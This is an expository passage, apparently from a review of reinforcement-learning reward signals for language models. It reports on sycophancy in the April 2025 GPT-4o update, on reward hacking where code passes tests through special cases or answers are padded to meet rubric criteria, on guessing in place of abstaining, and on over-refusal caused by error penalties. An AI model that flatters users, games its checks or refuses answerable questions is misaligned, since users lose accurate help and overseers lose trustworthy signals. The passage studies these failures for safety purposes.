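Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair reward models with extra data. They rewrote rejected answers to exaggerate an unwanted feature, then trained the models to score the originally chosen answer higher. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest drops on vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points). But disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% on list structure. The researchers attribute both increases to overcorrection, since the original models favoured these features no more often than people did.

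Fein and colleagues edited a reward model's internal activations to reduce its biases. To find a direction associated with length, they took the difference between the average activations for long and short answers. They then removed the component along that direction whenever the model scored an answer. The method reduced biases about length, hedging and the order of options, while average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. It failed on agreement, because every edit that reduced the reward for agreeing with mistaken users also reduced it for agreeing with users who were right, or did some other damage. Agreement is often a sign of a correct answer, so a correction can't simply remove the reward for it.

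The simplest way to correct length bias is to add a length penalty to the reward, but this can introduce other problems. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and subtracted points for every token. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became less predictive of whether it was right. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes. This probably happens because hedging takes up words and reward models already score it lower, so a policy penalized for length drops its hedges early.

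Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice benchmark would have called the penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that a tester can't use scores on a fixed set of answers to tell whether a correction worked, shifted the bias or lowered quality, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set constant and varies only the policy that training starts from. The test scores are then identical, but the trained policies turn out differently.

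The researchers reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that the correction had worked. Twelve showed that selecting answers or training with the corrected reward improved answer quality, but they did not track changes in other biases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a short training run or best-of-N selection with at least two different starting models, measuring length, confidence and sycophancy each time. They found that, among 14,375 answers to people whom others had judged to be in the wrong, those taking the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy as well as overconfidence, although their own training run showed no significant change in sycophancy.

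### Does the fault lie in the question?

Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that these repairs miss the cause, which is asking raters which answer is better. The right choice depends on who is asking, what they already know, and many qualities whose importance changes from case to case. A single choice loses nearly all of this information but keeps simple correlates such as agreement, and collecting more choices loses the same information again. Cheng proposes asking raters what is wrong with an answer instead. A false statement or a contradiction can be checked on its own, and each prohibition narrows the range of permitted answers. Cheng claims that with enough prohibitions, almost any answer still permitted will be acceptable.

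Cheng offers no new experiments but cites methods that learn only from bad examples. One method matched PPO in mathematics by penalising wrong reasoning without rewarding correct reasoning. Mathematics is a favourable case because a program can identify wrong answers, but a human rater who doesn't recognise a misconception won't list it as an error. Using a penalty instead of a reward also makes no difference by itself under GRPO, where a reward of +1 for an error-free answer gives exactly the same advantages as a reward of −1 for an answer with an error.

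One piece of Cheng's evidence is also weak. Cheng cites Sharma and colleagues for the claim that Claude, trained largely from written principles, is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on preferences. But Sharma and colleagues reported that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when challenged, and that GPT-4 was the model least swayed by a user's suggested answer.

The opposing view is that better data and corrections are enough. It has good support on jargon, vagueness and hedging, some on length, and much less on agreement with the user, where Cheng's argument is strongest. The two positions are closer than they sound, because asking raters whether the user's claim is true, and giving them the means to check, would also produce better data. Cheng also accepts that a list of prohibitions may not work for helpfulness, creativity and tone, and would keep using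 preferences for them. Since flattery is partly a matter of tone, some of the problem would remain.

### What users' reactions add

Raters follow a developer's guidelines, and their priorities can differ from those of the product's users. Users know what they wanted, and they give more feedback than any team of raters could. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

User feedback also lacks some of the protections that rating provides. A rater compares two answers to the same prompt, while a user normally reacts to only one. Users choose when to react, so the data over-represent the moments when they feel like responding. And if an answer corrects a user's mistaken belief, that same user judges the answer. OpenAI and Meta have both described the effects of adding such reactions to their training.

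### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had already released several updates to its personality and helpfulness. OpenAI usually tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated it. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions.

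Before launch, the combined model went through several checks:

- **Offline evaluations** generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- **A/B tests**, which give different versions of a product to different groups of users and compare the results, suggested that users liked the new model.
- **Expert testers** tried the model by hand, and some said that it "felt" slightly off.

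*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that engineers built many candidate versions and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety results. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user.

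The two accounts differ on how clearly anyone had identified the problem. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel before the launch to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI followed its user metrics over its testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

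The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI described more serious effects, saying the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

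OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This would be an instance of the weakening described earlier. The thumbs data probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI called its account an "early assessment", and it published neither the weights nor a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion internally, that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

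Within days, OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Its fuller review of 2 May focused on testing and release. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes offer an opt-in trial phase, and publish known limitations with each update. OpenAI did not say in either post whether it would keep using the thumbs signal in training, or at what weight.

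Fortune (2025) reported that outside experts saw no easy fix and thought that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Some experts were astonished that OpenAI had no sycophancy test, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The promise about long-term satisfaction also has a weakness, because a longer-term signal won't help if flattery brings people back. Daily return is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and it also favoured HH.

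The version OpenAI restored in the rollback, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly said that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. OpenAI kept the March version because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

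The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, and the investigation covered several versions of ChatGPT over many months, so these cases can't show what effect the thumbs signal had.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta's experiment isolates the effect of a user signal much better. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that users can attach to answers from the Meta AI chatbot. Users attach one to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether new users would stay. A 10-point increase in the share of answers with a heart on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week,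 compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a million answers to predict whether a user would react to an answer with a heart. Hearts were so rare that they raised the share of answers with hearts to 10% of the data. Every other answer counted as a negative example, so an excellent answer that drew no reaction had the same label as a bad one. The model distinguished the two groups well, and its scores depended little on answer length. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Filtering the data barely helped with refusals, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

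The main experiment trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, using a method with separate prompts for each reward. The weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) were the same in all three, and only the weight on predicted hearts differed. The researchers randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
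|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions in the live test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains are large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. A 28% increase on a rate of 0.1% is about 280 more hearts per million answers. The smaller gain is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

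Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because a reward model's score has no natural zero. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry scale, the larger drop of 0.25 means that raters would choose the baseline's answer over the new one about 56% of the time. Safety violations rose by about 1.3 points at either weight, so a developer couldn't have avoided the increase by choosing the lower weight.

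The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, which had also received most hearts in the training data. An overall average doesn't show these differences between kinds of conversation. Someone asking for advice about a partner may experience quite a different change from someone asking for a recipe, and is at more risk if the warmer tone comes with poorer judgement.

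The version with the highest heart weight also sometimes ended conversations for no reason, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" When a user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The researchers suggest counting hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, since a helpfulness model should give a farewell a good score at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

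### Why the live tests looked good

Meta and OpenAI each added a reward signal from users, and both saw favourable results in live tests along with a behaviour they didn't want. Meta's evidence is stronger because it varied only the weight on the heart reward, so the changes in its table can be attributed to that reward. OpenAI changed several things at once and released no such comparison. But Meta's published metrics don't include sycophancy, so its experiment can't confirm that user reactions caused GPT-4o's flattery.

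The habits were nearly opposite. HH did too much to prolong conversations, while Meta's model moved to end them. Knowing that a reward comes from user feedback is therefore not enough to predict a model's quirks. A developer also needs to know when people press a particular button and what the answers before it have in common.

The favourable live results were predictable. When the covariance rule is applied to the reward itself, the covariance is the reward's variance, which can't be negative, so in idealised training the average reward rises whenever answers differ in score. If the reward model predicts hearts well, live hearts rise too, whether the extra hearts come from better answers, warmer wording or more goodbyes. A live test that counts hearts can therefore show that the training worked as designed, but not that hearts were a good thing to train on.

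In Meta's figures, the share of messages with "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and hearts rose by 28%. If a message with "bye" gets twice the usual number of hearts, the extra "bye" messages would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the gain would then have another source, and the heart count can't be used to tell how much of it was real improvement and how much came from other habits that no one noticed.

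Han and colleagues scored answers from ten earlier models on 10,000 fixed prompts and found a 0.95 correlation between the models' average scores and their changes in live hearts. None of those models had been optimised directly for hearts, so none had been under pressure to exploit the reward model's mistakes. For the two models that were optimised for hearts, the average score rose by 18% and 33%, while live hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The scores predicted the direction and order of the changes correctly but overestimated their size. Even a perfect forecast of hearts would not measure accuracy, which the reward model judged poorly. Han and colleagues advise using the score only alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety.

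A live test can expose a quirk if it also records something that the new signal doesn't reward. Meta found the goodbyes by reading conversations and then counting how often a word appeared. OpenAI's A/B tests recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. All three can improve when users enjoy flattery, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among independent measures. Checking how often each version endorsed a user's false claim would have tested the suspicion directly, because that rate doesn't depend on how much users like the responses.

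## Rewards from answer checkers, rubrics and AI judges

Raters can prefer a wrong answer because it sounds confident, and users can prefer one because it agrees with them. A program that compares the final answer with a stored solution avoids both problems because it ignores tone, length and the user's opinion. It also costs so little to run that a developer can score millions of answers. Rubrics and AI judges bring some of these advantages to questions with no single right answer. Writing good criteria takes expertise, but an AI judge can apply them for far less than experts would cost, and the developer can see which criteria an answer met.

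These signals are still proxies. A checker rewards any answer that passes, including a lucky guess. An AI judge may have been trained on human preferences, so it can share the raters' biases.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Suppose a checker gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing has the higher average score whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this with an exam that gives no marks for a blank. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Under this checker, even a random date would score about 1/365 on average, which is more than "I don't know" would.

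Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular ones they reviewed grade answers as simply right or wrong, and the tenth may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Training on such scores also favors guessing over abstaining. Under GRPO, "I don't know" has a negative advantage if any other answer in the group is right, and an advantage of zero if none is. In *KARL* (2026), a study of training models to abstain, a right-or-wrong reward drove abstention to zero early in training while accuracy kept rising, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

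The remedy is to charge for errors. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, answering earns $p - (1-p)c$ on average. For this to be zero when $p$ equals some threshold $t$, the penalty has to be

$$c = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

With this penalty, answering scores higher on average than "I don't know" only when $p$ exceeds $t$. The penalty is 1 for $t = 0.5$, 3 for $t = 0.75$ and 9 for $t = 0.9$. (The paper prints 2 for $t = 0.75$, but its formula gives 3.) At $t = 0.75$, an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in each question, so that one model can answer more or less readily as the situation requires.

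A developer can also leave wrong answers at 0 and give $t$ points for "I don't know". GRPO then computes the same advantages as it would with the corresponding penalty for wrong answers, because the gaps between the three scores stay in the same proportion. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) combines a fixed penalty for wrong answers with an adjustable reward for "I don't know". It finds that moderate rewards for abstaining can reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

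### Training on an error penalty

The threshold rule describes an ideal test-taker. A policy trained on the penalty may behave quite differently, partly because GRPO can remove the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose a group contains two wrong answers and two that say "I don't know". With a penalty of 1, the wrong answers get an advantage of −1 and the abstentions +1. A penalty of 9 gives the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the larger gap. The penalty's size affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

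He, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that such groups are rare and become rarer during training. This explains why a model in an earlier experiment by other researchers ignored the threshold stated in its prompt. He and colleagues subtract the group average but don't divide by the standard deviation. That leaves very large penalties at high thresholds, so they also multiply all three rewards by $(1-t)^b$, which preserves the threshold, and raise $b$ from 0 to 1 over the run.

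As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks increased from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered increased from about 68% to 81%. That is still below the 90% accuracy required at the highest threshold. The shortfall was largest on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, where accuracy was on average 38 points below the threshold. When the researchers required the model to answer every question, it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 58.2% for a model trained on correctness alone.

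An error penalty can also make a policy refuse almost everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trace this to training mixtures on which answering every question loses points on average. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, answering gains an average of 0.8 points on easy questions with a 95% chance of a right answer, and loses 2.2 on hard questions with a 20% chance. If the mixture is half easy and half hard, the ideal policy would answer only the easy questions. But a policy's tendency to answer is partly shared across questions, so the losses on hard questions also make it refuse easy ones.

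Recovery is then slow, because a policy that almost never answers produces almost no right answers to reinforce. Che and colleagues prove that, in their model, the KL penalty's pull towards the starting policy fades at the same rate. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero because the policy makes fewer errors, so the training curve looks like progress.

The researchers tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On 500 held-out questions that it could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run without reward updates from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. The probability fell just as fast in a 7-billion-parameter model, stayed low for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered.

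*KARL* reports a similar surge of early abstention and falling accuracy with a penalty of 1, so the problem isn't confined to one set-up. But a penalty of 1 doesn't always cause collapse. Che and colleagues built their training mixture to meet the condition for collapse and made refusal depend on the answer's first token, and they cite other work where the same penalty reduced hallucination without runaway refusal. A developer can check for the condition before training by scoring the starting model's answers, excluding abstentions, and seeing whether the average is negative.

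### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to have the model answer every question and state how confident it is. The application can then withhold answers below whatever threshold it needs. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way with the reward

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure from weather forecasting. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out to

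$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets 0.36 on average if it reports 60%, but only 0.20 if it reports 100%. Reporting the true probability $p$ gives an average reward of $p^2$, so the model also gets more reward for finding answers that are more likely to be right. Without the separate correctness term, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would get a perfect score.

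The incentive to improve is weak on very hard questions, because $p^2$ hardly changes when $p$ is near zero. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score. They doubled the weight on correctness, and their 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of questions, with 94% accuracy. This was a single run. They also read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the result doesn't show that the model would state its confidence accurately in words.

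Damani and colleagues measured calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and an average gap of 0.37, the same gap that a model with that accuracy would have if it always claimed certainty. Adding the calibration term cut the gap to 0.03 and lowered accuracy to 62.1%. On mathematics, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy barely changed.

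There were three notable costs:

- **Length.** The average HotpotQA response grew from 92 to 249 tokens, mostly because the model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, the response took 113 tokens and the gap was 0.09, which is most of the benefit at a small part of the cost.
- **Unfamiliar questions.** On six other datasets the gap was 0.21. That was much better than the 0.46 from training on correctness alone, but too large for a user to take the stated number at face value. The model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.
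- **Lost accuracy in one variant.** For mathematics, the researchers also tried fine-tuning on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis first. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy outside mathematics was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model trained on correctness alone.

### Passing the check without doing the task

All these rewards depend on the checker being right. Zhang and colleagues list three concerns about programmatic checks: whether they run reliably, capture the task in their specification, and resist tampering. The specification is the hardest to fix, because a test suite covers only some cases. A program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs, or produce the right output with unmaintainable code.

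Training makes such shortcuts more common even if the reward doesn't favour them over real solutions. Suppose 20% of a policy's attempts at a programming task solve the problem, 2% pass only because they handle the tested inputs as special cases, and the rest fail. Real solutions and shortcuts get the same reward, so under the exponential formula their ratio stays at ten to one. Strong optimization pressure eliminates the failures, which raises the shortcuts from 2% to 9% of attempts. On a harder task, where 2% of attempts are still shortcuts but only 0.1% are real solutions, the shortcuts end up at 95%, so a test suite that is good enough for easy problems can produce a policy that mostly takes shortcuts on hard ones.

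Checkers also reject some correct answers. Damani and colleagues scored HotpotQA answers by exact text match, which rejects a correct answer if it is worded differently from the expected one. Training on such a check teaches the model the expected wording along with the facts. Using a language model to compare answers allows more varied wording, but Kalai and colleagues note that it will sometimes accept a confident wrong answer.

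In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prepared questions meant to make a model read a long document and reason from it, but found that a model could sometimes answer correctly from memory. One model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing it. After the researchers renamed entities and changed numbers in the standard, the model's score without the document fell to nearly zero.

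They then had a model answer every generated question with and without the altered document. They kept a question only if answers with the document met at least 60% of the criteria, answers without it met at most 30%, and the difference was at least 40 percentage points. On the first attempt, 32.5% of the questions failed. After supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 examples, the model trained on the filtered set reached 19.2% accuracy on a test of learning from documents, compared with 17.8% for the model trained on the unfiltered set. The filter catches only one shortcut, but other tasks can use the same method of removing the information that a real solution needs and checking whether answers still pass.

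Multiple-choice questions have a simpler version of the problem, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote many multiple-choice questions as open questions before training a model on images and text. This reduced the multiple-choice share of one dataset from 48% to 13%.

### From a list of criteria to a number

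A rubric reward needs a verdict on each criterion and a rule for combining the verdicts. In the usual version, an AI judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, and the software limits the result to between 0 and 1.

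Yu and colleagues use a program to check as many criteria as possible. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a position in an image, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model doesn't see the correct value, which it might otherwise copy. For criteria that require interpretation, an AI judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge doesn't see the image, because it might then work out the answer itself and give credit for something the response never stated.

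These precautions matter more in training than in testing, because the policy learns to produce whatever the judge consistently overrates. Yu and colleagues' judge was right on 95% of individual criteria. If its errors were independent, it would get every verdict right on only about 60% of ten-item rubrics. But a consistent error on a single criterion could do more harm than these random errors. Across three training sets, Yu and colleagues' full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than checking final answers alone, averaged over 15 benchmarks.

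A rubric can produce a bad reward even when every verdict is correct, because a weighted sum lets minor criteria make up for missing the most important one. For example, a medical rubric might have ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is that the answer tells a parent to seek urgent care. An answer that meets this criterion and three others scores 0.4, while an answer that omits it but meets six others scores 0.6.

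### Better rubric scores and worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested what this does to a trained model. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical questions, using checklists of typically 20 to 30 criteria combined by the weighted sum. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria of the kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The same AI judge, different from the one used in training, scored both.

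Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were four times as long as the untrained model's. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. Two AI judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they reached a stable decision.

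The researchers could see the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed. Mentioning a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. An answer could therefore score higher after losing its main advice and gaining a medical term. This test usefully complements the covariance rule because it doesn't depend on how often the starting model makes such changes.

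The researchers also tested other explanations. Lowering the limit on response length made answers 42% shorter but brought appropriateness only to 27.1. A stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness, but only by preventing the model from learning. Supervised fine-tuning on answers selected with the same kind of rubrics raised it to 66.3, so the data weren't the cause. Appropriateness recovered to about 35 or more when the researchers kept every criterion word for word and changed only how they combined the verdicts.

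Their proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. A group earns its points only if the answer meets all its criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. This raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. It recovers more than a third of the loss, but has clear limits:

- **Appropriateness is still 17 points below the untrained model's.** Points still add up across groups, so extra material continues to pay, and answers grew from about 3,000 to 9,800 characters. The researchers call this a trade-off, because the untrained model's cautious answers miss most of the detailed criteria. The two judges without a rubric disagree about which model is better.
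- **A simpler method works as well in medicine.** Asking the judge to read the whole checklist and give one overall score reached 36.7. The advantage of ProRubric shows in science, where it recovered 7.5 points and the simpler alternatives at most 3.2.
- **The evidence comes from AI judges and single replies.** On a separate set of labelled answers, the main judge agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect). But a good clinician would often ask a question before advising, and the experiments didn't test that.

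The damage also varies by subject. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved. This is a reason to test each subject separately before giving up on the weighted sum everywhere.

### The cost of controlling length and language

Wu and colleagues saw a milder version of the same pattern. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on questions about documents, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded the fraction of criteria met. The second stage raised accuracy on CL-bench, where an answer counts only if it meets every criterion, from 22.8% to 24.6%. The median answer also grew from 1,492 to 2,569 tokens, and the failure rate on criteria against hallucination rose by about 2%. The researchers suspect that the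 model wrote more to satisfy more criteria and made up some of the extra material.

They tried two corrections. One was a length penalty on the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, which began at 8,000 tokens and cancelled the reward at 16,000. Median reasoning length fell from 10,481 to 4,012 tokens, but accuracy fell from 24.6% to 20.91%, lower than before reinforcement learning. The final answers, at 1,754 tokens, were still longer than before reinforcement learning. The penalty had mostly removed reasoning that the model needed. The researchers didn't report whether it reduced hallucination.

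The other correction gave half the reward for the fraction of criteria met and half for meeting all of them. Accuracy went back to 22.8%, probably because so few answers met every criterion that the second half of the reward was usually zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had the same problem when it merged each rubric into a single group. In about two thirds of the sampled sets of answers, every answer received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. When a reward depends on meeting several criteria together, there must be few enough criteria that some answers meet them all.

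Rewards for readability can also lower performance. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning with answer checkers. Its reasoning often mixed languages, which the checkers did not penalize. The developers added a language-consistency reward, equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. In their comparison, this reward slightly lowered performance, which they accepted because people found the reasoning easier to read.

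They added this reward to the accuracy reward. If a correct answer earns 1 point, then a correct answer reasoned entirely in the wrong language scores the same as a wrong answer reasoned entirely in the right language. Few real answers are that extreme, but the example shows how much a style reward can offset correctness when the two are added. Yu and colleagues instead set the whole reward to zero if a response mixes languages. This prevents a wrong answer from earning points for its language, but a correct answer with a language slip then scores no higher than a wrong one.

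### Signals and their usual quirks

The last column of this table lists signs that a developer can measure, usually by tracking something the signal doesn't reward.

| Signal | What it catches | Usual quirk | How the quirk shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater comparisons | Unhelpful, unclear or badly judged answers | Length, lists, confident tone, agreement with the user | Reward rises mainly because answers get longer; the model adopts users' wrong suggestions |
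| User reactions | Answers that people using the product dislike | Flattery, or whatever tends to accompany the reaction | Reactions improve while accuracy or helpfulness falls; stock phrases spread |
| Answer checkers and tests | Wrong results, however persuasive | Guessing and shortcuts that pass the check | "I don't know" disappears; scores drop on new tests |
| Error penalties | Wrong answers given instead of "I don't know" | Refusing questions the model can answer | Reward rises towards zero while the share of questions answered falls |
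| Calibration terms | Stated confidence that doesn't match accuracy | Longer responses; unreliable confidence on new subjects | Contradictory answers all get high confidence |
| Rubrics with an AI judge | Missing content in open-ended answers | Padding that meets easy criteria and buries the main point | Rubric score rises while held-out criteria or blind comparisons get worse |
| Safety scores | Harmful content | Refusing harmless requests | Refusals rise on safe questions that resemble dangerous ones |
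| Length terms | Padding | Missing caveats, too little reasoning, quick guesses | Accuracy falls on open-ended or multi-step questions |
| Readability and format rewards | Mixed languages and broken formatting | Correct form at some cost in correctness | Format scores approach their maximum while accuracy slips |

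## Adding several signals into one score

Developers who train on several signals usually multiply each one by a weight and add the results. With weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for brevity, one point of correctness adds as much to the total as four points of brevity. This does not necessarily give correctness four times the influence on training, because a signal's influence also depends on how large its scores are, how much they vary between answers, and how often the policy can earn them.

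### Why a weight isn't an influence

Let $r_{ij}$ be the score that signal $i$ gives answer $j$, and let $w_i$ be the signal's weight. If the developer adds the weighted scores and applies GRPO to the total, answer $j$'s advantage is

$$A_j = \sum_i \frac{w_i\,(r_{ij} - \bar r_i)}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the group's average on signal $i$ and $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ is the standard deviation of the totals. Each signal contributes its weight times the answer's distance from the group average on that signal. If $\sigma_i$ is the signal's own standard deviation within the group, then $w_i\sigma_i$ is a reasonable measure of its influence.

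Signals often have different ranges. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools, using a correctness score between −3 and 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. With equal weights, a perfect tool call scores 6 points more than a completely wrong one, while perfect formatting adds only 1.

Even when both signals have the same range, one may vary more than the other and so influence the combined score more than its weight suggests. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.8 and politeness a weight of 0.2. If the answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.05 in helpfulness and 0.5 in politeness, multiplying each weight by its standard deviation gives 0.04 for helpfulness and 0.10 for politeness, so politeness has two and a half times as much influence.

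The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail signal depends on how many answers pass. If a fraction $p$ pass, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when half of them pass and 0.1 when 1% do. At equal weights, a format check that half the answers pass would have about five times the influence of a maths check that 1% pass. In groups of 16 answers, 85% of groups would contain no correct maths answer, and the format check alone would determine the advantages in those groups.

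Correlated signals also add to each other's influence. If a helpfulness score and a coherence score nearly always agree, they act like a single signal with their combined weight.

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) advises developers to log what each component contributes to the score instead of relying on its coefficient. They can start before training, using the sample of answers they scored for the covariance rule. They need to keep measuring during training because the spreads change as the policy learns.

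### Four answers, combined three ways

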